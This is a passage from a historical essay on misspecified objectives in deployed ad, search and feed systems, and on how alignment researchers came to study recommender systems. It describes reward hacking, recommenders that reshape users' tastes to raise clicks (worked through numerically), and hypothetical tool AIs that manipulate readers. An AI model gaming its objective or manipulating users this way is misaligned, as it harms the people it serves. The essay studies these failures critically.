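By the usual test, a difference as large as the one on Reuters would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. That probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats every ad as independent, and ads for the same first name tended to be alike. For example, 81 percent of the Reuters ads for people called Dustin, a mostly white name, mentioned an arrest. In effect, the sample may be closer to 62 first names (one of the 63 produced no usable people) than to 1,126 ads. The gap was also smaller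 among the people she had found through the site for active internet users, at 57 percent against 51, though it ran in the same direction in each sample.

Sweeney described a plausible cause, though she did not claim to know the actual one. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad for the same search. Google's program first showed them equally often, then gradually favoured whichever got more clicks. If, for some name, "Arrested?" got 6 clicks in 100 showings and the neutral version got 4, the program would show "Arrested?" more and more often. If searchers were more likely to click it when the name sounded black, the program would learn to discriminate without any data on race. The advertiser might instead have supplied different texts for different names, although its founders told Sweeney that it had not, or the way Google stored ads for quick delivery might have skewed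 the results.

If clicks were the cause, this is a clear case of reward misspecification. Google counted a click as a success without considering the person named in the ad. The result could have occurred even if neither Google nor the advertiser wanted it. It resembles the technical failures Yudkowsky described in 2008, except that the system was already in use and US employment law had dealt with this kind of harm for decades. On the Reuters site, black names received neutral ads at 77 percent of the rate for white names. Sweeney pointed out that regulators treat a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of discrimination in hiring.

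### The bug that raised revenue

Microsoft's engineers found a misleading objective by accident. During an experiment at Bing, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Among those users, queries per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explained how this happened and why it mattered in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*.

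The experiment was an A/B test, in which a company randomly divides users between the current version of a product and a changed one, then compares the two groups. Bing ran thousands of these. To decide which changes to keep, engineers need what Kohavi and colleagues called an overall evaluation criterion, a number used to judge which version did better. Bing's executives had made its share of all search queries and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so queries and revenue were obvious candidates, and the bug raised both substantially.

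Queries rose because people who did not find what they wanted had to search again. People also clicked the ads more, because the ads had not changed but now looked good compared with the results. This second effect was substantial. If queries rose by 10 percent and revenue by 30 percent, revenue per query rose by about 18 percent (1.30 / 1.10).

To see which numbers could be trusted, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly total of queries into three factors:

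queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. If 1,000 users each have 10 Bing sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, they make 20,000 queries a month. If worse results mean they need 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. After a few months, some start using Google, and the average falls to 8 sessions a month. The total is then 17,600, well below the original 20,000. A two-week test would capture the rise in queries per session but miss most of the fall in sessions.

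Experimenters set the number of users when they divide people into groups, so that number cannot show which version of a search engine is better. Queries per session should usually fall, since a good search engine answers quickly, but a fall can also mean that people have given up. Sessions per user should rise if people are satisfied and come back, so Bing made this measure a key component of its criterion for comparing versions. Its engineers still tried to increase revenue, but without reducing measures such as sessions per user.

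Kohavi and colleagues remarked that if the short-term numbers really had matched the long-term goals, Bing would have made its results worse on purpose. This mismatch is a clear example of reward misspecification in a working product with millions of users. They already had a general rule about the problem. The first item on an earlier list of pitfalls, which they quoted, was choosing a criterion that is easy to beat by doing something clearly wrong "from a business perspective".

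They described another experiment in which extra code made the site slightly slower whenever someone clicked, and the number of recorded clicks went up. Users were not clicking more, but the delay gave browsers more time to report each click before moving to the next page. The count rose much as Omohundro's chess robot could raise its count of wins without winning, though nothing had been trying to raise the number of clicks.

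At Bing, people made the final decision, which was the important difference from the robot. The engineers could see that the results were terrible, so they distrusted the numbers. A change that made results only slightly vaguer and raised queries by half a percent would have looked like an ordinary improvement. Amazon had made this sort of mistake with pop-up ads, which kept winning its A/B tests on short-term revenue. The ads stayed up for months, until the company could show that they reduced customers' happiness and its own revenue in the long run.

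### Learning to ignore ads

Google's search ads group measured such slow effects directly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, explained that the effect seen in a short test may not predict the final one, because users change their behaviour in response to the product. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, mainly studied "ads blindness", in which people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. The reverse, "sightedness", happens when the ads get better.

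To separate learning from the immediate effect of a change, the researchers showed one group of users more ads than another for several weeks, then showed both groups the same ads. If the first group still clicked less, the difference had to come from what its members had learned. The researchers could also track learning as it happened by comparing people who had been in the test for weeks with people who had entered it that day.

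A made-up example shows how fewer ads can bring in more money. Say a phone user sees 100 ads a month and clicks on 2 percent of them, at 50 cents a click, which earns Google $1.00. Google then drops the worst half. The user sees 50 ads and clicks on 3 percent, which earns 75 cents, so in a short test the change looks like a mistake. Over the next few months the user learns that the remaining ads are worth looking at, and the click rate rises to 4.2 percent. Google now earns $1.05.

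After experiments in 2013 and similar studies, Google halved the number of search ads on mobile devices. The researchers estimated that users responded so well that long-term revenue rose. In *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Greg Linden, who had helped build Amazon's recommender, called the researchers' paper a favourite and added that too many ads also made people less likely to come back at all. LinkedIn later ran similar experiments on its feed, and *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) described revenue and engagement as often conflicting.

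Google's work on estimating long-term value, which had been under way since at least 2007, is the best evidence that companies could correct a misspecified objective without help from safety researchers. The correction worked because harming users eventually cost Google revenue. Google was still aiming for revenue and had only become better at measuring it.

### Feedback loops as an engineering problem

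Other engineers studied feedback loops. Bottou, Peters and colleagues used Bing's ad placement as their main example in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012). One of them, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had helped design adPredictor. They pointed out that the choice of ads affects the program's later data, whether users come back, and how much advertisers bid next time. A model that only finds correlations in past data cannot predict what will happen after the system changes, because the data came from the old system.

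Their method relied on small random variations in what Bing had done. Suppose that it showed few ads on a random 900 of 1,000 pages and many ads on the other 100, and got 90 clicks from the first group and 13 from the second. An engineer wants to know what would have happened with an even split. Pages with few ads were 90 percent of the data and should be 50, so each of their clicks counts as 0.5 / 0.9 of a click. Each click on the other pages counts as 0.5 / 0.1. The estimate is

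90 × 0.556 + 13 × 5 = 50 + 65 = 115 clicks.

Bing could thus test a policy without running it. The simple calculation assumes that users and advertisers would behave as before. Bottou and colleagues extended it to advertisers who adjust their bids, but changes in a user's habits over a year are much harder to model this way. The method also doesn't test whether clicks are the right thing to predict. It makes a system better at reaching whatever goal it has, which could help or harm users.

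D. Sculley, who had worked on Google's click predictor, and others at Google discussed feedback loops in two papers, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014) and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). "Technical debt" is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The group warned particularly about hidden feedback loops, in which two programs influence each other through the outside world. In an example from the 2014 paper, one program predicts how often people will click each headline on a news page, and another uses those click rates to decide how large to print the headlines. Larger headlines get more clicks, so the second program enlarges them further, and every headline on the page might keep growing.

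Each program has a sensible objective, and the fault appears only when the two run together, so checking either objective alone would not reveal it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used nearly the same example in 2016, with popular ads in place of headlines, to illustrate how an AI system's reward can go wrong. The Google engineers had mostly presented the fault as a maintenance problem, because a system that slowly changes its own inputs is hard to test and repair.

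### Facebook's experiment on mood

In June 2014 a Facebook experiment caused more public anger than anything else described here. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. The feed randomly hid from some users some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and from others some of the posts that contained negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts, selected without regard to emotional content.

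People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote posts in which the share of positive words was 0.1 percentage points lower and the share of negative words 0.04 points higher. For people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect is about one word in a thousand. Counting words is a crude way to measure mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word. Kramer and the co-authors argued that small effects add up on a site of Facebook's size, and estimated that the effect they found would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

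Critics objected mainly that nobody had asked the users for permission. Facebook relied on the general terms that people accept when they open an account. The journal, *PNAS*, published an expression of concern that the data collection might not have met the usual principles of informed consent. Kramer apologized for the anxiety the paper had caused, and in October Facebook announced stricter internal review of its research.

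The anger about consent drew attention away from the experiment's result. Facebook's ordinary ranking already decided which posts people saw, every day and for far more people than the experiment did. If leaving out posts can change what users write, ranking posts by clicks or comments may also change it, as a side effect that the objective does not measure, though the experiment did not test this. The experiment did look at something other than clicks and revenue, although Kramer said Facebook had partly worried that friends' negativity would make people avoid the site.

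### What the engineers' methods missed

The engineers' safeguards worked when harm to users eventually became a loss to the company. Sessions per user, the metric engineers used to correct Bing's mistake, reveals bad search results because dissatisfied users can switch to another search engine. It is less useful for a news feed, where someone may open the app twenty times a day out of habit and wish it were five, because all twenty sessions would count as success.

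The table gives a rough judgement of whether a company's usual experiments would have caught each problem.

| Problem | Would the usual metrics record it? |
|---|---|
| Poor search results | Yes, if the test tracks how often people return |
| Too many ads | Yes, but only over months |
| Headlines that keep growing | Probably not at first, because clicks go up |
| "Arrest" ads on black names | No, the person harmed is not the one who clicks |
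| Narrower political news | No, readers may well come back more often |
| Lower mood | Only if it changes how often people visit |

A/B tests compare users who got a change with users who did not, so they cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups. If a new ranking rule leads website owners to write more sensational pages, everyone sees those pages, and the difference between the groups is close to zero. The loss of common experience that worried Sunstein would affect a whole society, so randomly dividing its members into groups would not measure it. Slow effects are also hard to measure, because running a test for longer does not always make the result more precise, as Kohavi and colleagues found for several of Bing's key metrics.

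Companies may have done more than they published. They had little reason to publicize harms that did not affect revenue, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Google had checked ads for racial bias and kept quiet about it. Public knowledge of the "arrest" ads comes from Sweeney, who typed 1,373 of the names into the search boxes by hand.

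## Google Maps and the argument over tools and agents, 2011–2014

Between 2011 and 2014, people who worried about advanced AI repeatedly discussed Google Maps as they argued about whether a far more capable AI could work the same way, suggesting a plan and leaving the decision to a person. Hardly anyone in these exchanges asked how Google's existing software was affecting its users.

### A phone call in May 2011

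On 10 May 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, about whether the Institute's work was useful. Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript along with the emails that followed. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where doing something is better than waiting. Karnofsky compared the Institute's research to trying to design Facebook before anyone used the Internet.

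Amodei suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon produce insights "that change our opinion on the nature of intelligent systems". Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google, which was working on AGI. He expected more from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups.

Both guesses were reasonable. DeepMind, an AGI start-up, produced some of the decade's best-known AI research, though mostly after Google bought it in 2014. Researchers at Google and Facebook also did much to develop the neural networks that safety researchers now study. But Tallinn made an exception for Google only because of its AGI project, so in his view its search and ad systems were no reason to pay attention to the company.

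Amodei also had a more basic doubt. Tallinn had compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what they expected. He thought the categories of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to what happened. He did not suggest what the danger might look like instead.

### Karnofsky's model of a safe AI

Karnofsky asked by email why a very capable AI would have to act in the world. On 15 May he offered Google Maps as a model. You tell it where you want to go, and it shows you a route but does not drive your car. If you dislike a road, you can ask for another route.

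Three days later he wrote the idea out as a short program. In words, it does the following:

1. Work out a utility function U from what the user asks for.
2. For each possible action a, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data D.
3. Find the action with the highest value of U(prediction(a, D)).
4. Report that action to the user, with its likely consequences.

Except for the last step, this is close to the utility maximizer that safety writers already feared. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he saw no reason for it to do anything but calculate.

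Tallinn thought the prediction function hid all the problems. He also pointed out that someone could easily turn such a system into an agent. A trivial "master program" could repeatedly ask it which data to send over the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then send that data. Competition would push owners to turn their systems into agents, since waiting for people wastes time. Karnofsky accepted that a master program would probably be easy to add, but expected people to be careful about adding one. He was more worried about a greedy user asking the system how to take over the world.

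By June, Tallinn and Karnofsky were arguing about probabilities. As Tallinn understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99 percent sure that the first AGI would resemble Google Maps, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous AGI. If the three claims are independent, each must be about 99.7 percent likely for all three to be 99 percent likely together. At 80 percent each, the joint probability is 51 percent. Tallinn put it below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent. Karnofsky said Tallinn's summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough.

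Karnofsky based his confidence on existing software. He wrote on 22 June that "pretty much all software developed to date" fitted the Google Maps description, because it made suggestions to people and acted alone only once they were very confident this was safe.

Tallinn and Karnofsky did discuss the dangers of narrow AI, meaning systems that are good at one kind of task. On 13 June Tallinn recalled that a critic of the Institute had called narrow AI an imminent danger, and he thought it was valid to ask how powerful people with such systems could become. Nine days later he proposed setting aside the near-term role of narrow AI to concentrate on the Google Maps scenario. Karnofsky mostly expected narrow AI to make the Institute's work obsolete, for example through a program that did philosophy better than people. Neither discussed narrow systems that harm their users while working as intended.

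### The published objection and Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute on the forum LessWrong. Another user reposted part of it as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which gives his definitions of tool AI and agent AI. Both kinds of program use an existing data set D to calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P. A tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, including the likely effects of A and some good alternatives, whereas an agent carries out A.

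Karnofsky thought programmers could build either a tool or an agent whenever the calculation was a separate step, as it was in nearly all modern software. He counted Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri and IBM's quiz program Watson as tools. Watson had acted as an agent when it competed on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best answers with their scores. A tool might misunderstand a question, but it had no overall goal, so it had no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky complained that the Institute and its allies had assumed AGI would be an agent. Omohundro, for instance, had defined AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world.

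Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, which is an action. He answered that a tool treats its existing data as fixed and can show its user what further data would help. He added that people could gradually let it collect some data without review, once tests had shown that this worked as intended.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), the Institute's main researcher argued that Karnofsky's program depended on four parts nobody had specified. It had to understand what the user wanted, model the world, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain that plan. He thought the explanation might be very hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn and you ask why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. After a dozen answers that users have to take on faith, the program's designers might reward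 it for being understood, which would make it optimize what happens in the user's head.

Yudkowsky adapted a commenter's example in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program displays a message that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient despairs and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. The program has no robot arms or master program attached, and it causes harm only through what a person does after reading the screen. This is the point in the reply most relevant to web systems, though Yudkowsky was describing a program that could predict how a reader would react and choose its words accordingly.

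He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software they interact with, so they overestimate how much software needs their approval. He was right, and ad auctions would have been another good example, since users saw the results but had no part in the decision.

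The two continued in the comments. Karnofsky said that he could not follow Google Maps' internal calculations either, but its route map let him understand its predictions. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps was far simpler than a brain, and that it would be much harder to work out why the winning Netflix Prize program, "a blend of 107 different algorithms", made a given prediction. (The number 107 comes from an earlier stage of the contest.) Karnofsky suspected that the winners had good interfaces for understanding their recommendations, and said he might look into it, though not as a high priority.

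Yudkowsky was probably right about the Netflix program, and in 2007 Greg Linden had made a similar complaint about an earlier version of the blend. Both men used a recommender system as evidence about whether people could understand a future AI's reasoning. They did not argue about how its recommendations affected viewers.

### An ad ranker as a test case

An ad ranker is a useful test of Karnofsky's distinction because it looks like a tool. It produces a short list that the searcher is free to ignore. The table compares the ranker with Google Maps as Karnofsky described it.

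| | Google Maps | Ad ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the goal? | The driver | The search company |
| Who sees the output? | The driver | The searcher |
| What action does it score? | Driving a route | Showing an ad |
| Who carries out the action? | The driver | The program |
| Where do the data come from? | A fixed set | Partly from clicks on ads it chose |

Google Maps can display a route without driving it, so a person can intervene between the calculation and the action. An ad ranker scores the act of showing an ad, so displaying its answer is itself the action. Under a literal reading of Karnofsky's definition, the ad ranker is therefore an agent.

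People could in principle approve each choice, but Google's click predictor made many billions of predictions a day. At one second per check, checking one billion of them would take about 35,000 people a full eight-hour day.

The data set isn't fixed either, because the ranker learns from clicks on the ads it has shown. Some rankers deliberately showed ads whose click rates were uncertain, to learn about them. Even a route planner has this problem once enough people use it. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and the back road 25. If the planner sends thousands of drivers to the motorway, the trip may take 35 minutes, and the prediction will have been wrong because drivers acted on it.

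Karnofsky's point about trickery also needs qualifying. Suppose two ads for antivirus software have equal bids. One says "Your computer may be infected", and 6 percent of the people who see it click on it, while only 4 percent click on the other, plainer ad. The ranker will favour the alarming ad and charge its advertiser less per click. As Karnofsky would expect, the ranker doesn't intend to deceive anybody, but searchers still see the misleading ad, and other advertisers learn to write similar ones.

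He could reasonably reply that the real user is the company. Its engineers choose P, study reports on the ranker's performance and test changes before adopting them, much like the gradual, tested delegation he recommended for data collection. That fairly describes how Google and Microsoft worked, but it protects searchers only to the extent that the company's tests measure the effects on them. Bing's main metrics had risen when a bug ruined its search results.

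The ranker also did not belong in the same class as the agents Yudkowsky feared. It optimized for the next click and did not plan ahead, so nothing would have led it to gather resources or resist being switched off. The distinction between tools and agents depends on whether a person or the system takes the last step, which reveals little about how dangerous an ad ranker is. The danger depends more on what the ranker maximizes, over what time span, and whether its outputs affect its later data.

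### "All the statistical machine learning stuff, fine"

In October 2013, Karnofsky and Amodei met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of MIRI, as the Institute was now called. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, also attended. Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

Amodei thought it likely that in 10 or 20 years somebody, probably Google, would use statistical methods to build a system that sees about as well as people do. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put such a system inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to, provided that the algorithm was well understood and that it only described the world and made no decisions. "All the statistical machine learning stuff, fine," he said. He was scared of a "boiling soup" of mutating programs that nobody understood, but he said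 very few modern algorithms matched that description, except perhaps Eurisko.

He then said that programs that learn what to do were also fine if nobody used them to decide how an AI should modify itself. He was "a little nervous" about what such programs would do to the outside world, but still considered them basically fine. He limited these judgments to the existing level of computing power, and would worry much more about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

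Yudkowsky was answering a narrow question about which components someone could safely use in a future AI, though out of context his remark sounds like a claim that Google's products were harmless. Nobody asked him what he was nervous about. An ad or news ranker would mostly fall under his qualification about the outside world, because it determines what people see.

By 2013 Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. MIRI was working on something else because its leaders doubted anyone could make such a system safe after building it. Yudkowsky thought some of its parts might be reusable, but that the overall design would have to be safe from the start. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, and that more technical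 research would let developers add safety later.

Yudkowsky was less well informed about where machine learning was going. He said of neural networks, "they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky replied that the newer networks were different because researchers could look inside them and see which categories they were forming. He thought people now preferred methods with transparent internals. A year earlier, a neural network had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the networks that followed were mostly harder to understand.

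### No gradual series of disasters

Yudkowsky worried mainly about what he called context change. A program might behave well in 10,000 tests and then fail once it became superintelligent, because its circumstances no longer resembled those of the tests. Steinhardt objected that circumstances change all the time. If Google changed its web address, a program that relied on the old one would break. He argued that a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that the problems were similar at a sufficiently fundamental level, but he expected many more things to change at once in the move to superintelligence.

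On this view, failures in existing systems, such as a misleading ad or a bad recommendation, were poor preparation for the real problem. He said he would have been much more optimistic about civilization handling that problem if he had expected AI disasters to come one after another, each somewhat worse than the last. But he did not expect people to meet the relevant kind of failure until an AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

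Yudkowsky also doubted that companies would solve the problem on the way to AGI. Steinhardt mentioned programs that infer a driver's goals by watching them drive, and expected more such methods as goals became too complicated to write by hand. Yudkowsky had not heard of this as a type of reinforcement learning. He expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction, so its developers would never need to solve the harder version. Commercial language models have since made that forecast look wrong.

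Karnofsky argued for waiting until there was something to experiment on. He wanted a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI", because starting with pure theory seemed strange to him. Microsoft and Google were already running thousands of experiments on programs that learned from people, but nobody in the conversation proposed using search ranking or a news feed as the laboratory.

### What makes people say "Yay"

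The passage that best describes a recommender system came from an argument about paperclips. Steinhardt suggested that an AI would need to understand what people really want just to predict them. Yudkowsky replied that it would learn what people agree with, which he called the category of things that make humans say "Yay", and that this category would include every way of fooling them.

Amodei objected that a crack addict's brain must be very different from that of someone living a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky agreed that the two people would differ, but argued that a system that only has to predict their behaviour need not decide which life is better. He said that an AI with a false belief makes failed predictions and can correct itself, because "reality bites back", while an AI with the wrong values can still predict perfectly.

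Google's click predictor adjusted its weights the same way whether a user was glad to have followed an ad or regretted it. More data would improve its click forecasts without showing which clicks users regretted. Yudkowsky had explained why this happens, but he applied the explanation to a machine that would need to understand people in order to remove them as obstacles.

Amodei came closer to describing the problem with live systems. He thought the dangerous case was a feedback loop in which an AI's plans took account of how people would respond to what it told them. He suggested limiting how many rounds of feedback an AI could go through before its designers changed it significantly, and letting it store as little as possible between rounds. Yudkowsky said clearing its memory would not help, because whatever had led the AI to manipulate someone the first time would lead it to do so again.

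With a news feed, clearing the memory would also fail because readers would keep the habits they had picked up, publishers would go on writing the headlines that had worked, and a new program trained on their behaviour would learn much the same lessons. Amodei's description also narrowly excludes the click predictors of the time, which learned from people's responses but did not plan around them. He and Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with others in 2016.

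The conversation included one harm from ordinary software. Bostrom had consulted Yudkowsky about a handbook chapter on machine ethics, which was supposed to cover current problems. Yudkowsky "really reached" for one and imagined a bank whose neural network turned down people with black names. The bank had barred the network from using race, but the network had found something correlated with it. He said something like this had then basically happened, perhaps involving birthplaces. He called the failure "extremely crude and basic" and said the problems of modern machine ethics were not very interesting or complicated.

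That same year, Latanya Sweeney published her findings on ads suggesting that someone had been arrested, and proposed a similar mechanism to explain them. Yudkowsky had worked out from first principles how a learning system could discriminate without anyone intending it. He set the problem aside because he found it too easy, which is a sensible way to choose research problems, but an easy problem can still affect many people.

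### Existing systems in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's longer works

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is a long paper on how quickly a self-improving AI might advance. It treats existing AI mainly as a record of attempts that had not started an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky suggested estimating the chance that the next advance would start one with a method such as Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a probability of

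1 / (n + 2).

After 50 failures, for example, the chance is 1/52, or about 2 percent. Yudkowsky concluded only, more loosely, that the chance was much less than half for the next advance, but much higher for at least one of the many advances over the coming decades. The calculation does not include the number of users, so a search engine with a billion users counts no more than a program in a university lab.

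Yudkowsky mentioned Google by name for a different reason. Larry Page had said publicly that he was interested in "real AI", and Google was funding some researchers in the field. Yudkowsky understood this to be basic research, with no attempt to build an AGI within five years. Like Tallinn in 2011, he was interested in what Google might build next.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses products more. In an opening survey of the state of AI, Bostrom listed navigation software and systems that recommend books and music, and called Google's search engine arguably the greatest AI system yet built. He presented these as examples of progress, and the survey does not discuss how recommendations affect the people who follow them.

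Bostrom took up Karnofsky's proposal in a later chapter. In 2011 Tallinn had quoted the draft book, which divided advanced AI into oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, and sovereigns that act on an open-ended mandate. The published version added tools as a fourth type. Bostrom objected that a very capable tool would have to search for solutions by itself, and could find ones its designers had never considered. In one experiment, researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The process produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

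Bostrom did describe one failure of live commercial software at length, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One firm's program was selling a large number of contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. Bostrom concluded that a program will keep following a sensible assumption after the assumption has stopped being true.

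In the 2010 Flash Crash, which *Superintelligence* describes, trading volume effectively served as a proxy objective and the trading programs formed a feedback loop. The book therefore does show how ordinary software can go wrong in the way that feeds later did. Public evidence made the crash easier to study. American regulators published a detailed report within five months, while outsiders had no comparable record of what Facebook's feed had shown people or what they did next.

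## How recommender systems entered alignment research, 2015–2022

Safety researchers began to mention web systems as examples of the problem they studied in 2015, usually in a sentence or two. By 2019 they were arguing specifically that a recommender system can get more clicks by changing what its users like. Researchers then reproduced the effect in simulations. There was much less evidence about real users, and people in the field disagreed about whether recommenders were worth their time.

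### Bridges, feeds and growing ads

Jacob Steinhardt, the graduate student who had questioned Yudkowsky in 2013, published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* in 2015. He argued that machine learning systems were already engineered less carefully than bridges, and that highly capable AI would probably need further precautions. Learned models were opaque and fragile. One program that picked out names in text was right 92 percent of the time on one dataset and 58 percent on another that looked similar. He also wrote that changing one part of a learning system can disrupt all the others, citing the paper on technical debt by Sculley's group at Google, which also described the headlines that kept growing.

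Steinhardt listed "aggregation of information feeds" alongside financial trading as a task that people were handing over to opaque systems. He also restated Yudkowsky's point from 2013 that false beliefs get corrected through contact with reality but wrong values do not. He added that copying values from people's behaviour would not solve this, because people often act against their own values.

Steinhardt had limited himself to global catastrophes, though, and thought an AI system that harmed a few people was perhaps only a matter for the courts.

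In June 2016 Steinhardt, Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and two others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Olah introduced it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper's main example was a cleaning robot that might close its eyes if its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess.

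"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an ad system as an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The system shows popular ads in larger type, which brings them more clicks, so an ad that was briefly popular by luck ends up permanently on top. Clicks then stop showing which ads are useful, which is what the designers had wanted them to measure. The loop is nearly the same as the one in Google's example of headlines that keep growing. The paper called it a special case of Goodhart's law and cited Bottou's group for the ad example.

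"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) did not treat feedback loops in ad systems as dangerous yet. It said engineers could catch an obviously broken system in testing or replace it later, "leading only to a temporary loss of revenue". That loss fell on the company, and the paper did not mention the people who had clicked the ads. It expected the problem to get worse in systems that act over longer periods, and later research on recommenders began with such systems.

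*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was about accidents, in which designers have an objective in mind but their system produces "harmful and unexpected results". This definition arguably excludes a feed that does exactly what its owner intended but is bad for its users. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared the earlier paper's definitions with failures of deployed systems to find what the definitions left out.

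Christiano gave a more general reason to study existing methods in a November 2016 essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment. He argued that people might build AGI by scaling up known machine learning techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers could start working on alignment right away, using those techniques. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, had doubted in 2013 that anyone could make such a system safe after building it. Christiano, too, was writing about future systems, but if he was right, it made sense for safety researchers to examine programs that learn from human behaviour.

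Some AI researchers did not want short-term and long-term issues discussed together. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled watching that summer's four White House symposia on AI, where speaker after speaker insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

### Russell's predictable user

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell used social media as an example of AI that was already pursuing the wrong objective. He wrote that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can change users so that their clicks are easier to predict, as well as learn what they like. He suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, in which case the algorithm would get more clicks by making users' views more extreme.

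In the growing ad example, the program's data stop measuring what the designers wanted to know. But in Russell's case the data are accurate, and the predictions are right because the user has changed to fit them.

A two-day example shows when this pays. A recommender picks one item a day for a user with varied interests. If it shows a long news analysis, the user clicks with probability 0.5 and keeps the same tastes. If it shows an angry political clip, the user clicks with probability only 0.4, but seeing the clip changes the user's tastes. The next day the user clicks on clips like it with probability 0.8. The recommender maximizes

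clicks on day 1 + γ × clicks on day 2,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the future. Its two main options are:

analysis on both days: 0.5 + 0.5γ

clip on both days: 0.4 + 0.8γ

A short-sighted recommender, with γ = 0, compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the analysis. It does the same the next day because the user has not changed. A far-sighted one, with γ = 1, compares 1.0 with 1.2 and shows the clip. The recommender switches to the clip once γ exceeds 1/3. To make this choice, it needs only data showing that people who see such clips early click more later, not a theory of persuasion.

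The clips were worth 0.4 a day by the user's original tastes, or 0.8 in total, compared with 1.0 for the analysis. The user was therefore worse off by their original standards, even though clicks rose. Whether that is a harm depends on whose standards count. The numbers would be the same for someone who had gradually come to love opera through a recommender's suggestions.

One clip rarely changes a user's tastes, so suppose it does so only with probability q. With γ = 1, the gamble loses 0.1 clicks today and gains 0.3q tomorrow, so q has to exceed 1/3 for the gamble to be worthwhile. If the user makes 100 more visits instead of one, q only has to exceed 1/300, so a longer horizon makes much weaker influences worth pursuing.

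Short-sightedness offers only partial protection. If the user's initial probability of clicking on the clip had been 0.55, the short-sighted recommender would have shown it to get the immediate click, and the user's tastes would have changed anyway.

Companies had reasons to optimize recommendations for longer-term results, and in 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google reported live experiments on YouTube with a reinforcement learning recommender trained to count later rewards as well as the next click. A recommender with a discount factor γ above zero had therefore been tested on real viewers, though nobody outside the company could tell how it affected them.

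### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) described Russell's mechanism in general terms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can drive away people who are hard to predict, which changes the mix of users, P(x). It can also change the interests of those who stay, which changes P(y | x), the chance that a person of type x clicks on item y. Engineers usually assume that the system will do neither. If they measure only accuracy, a gain from changing users counts the same as a gain from better predictions.

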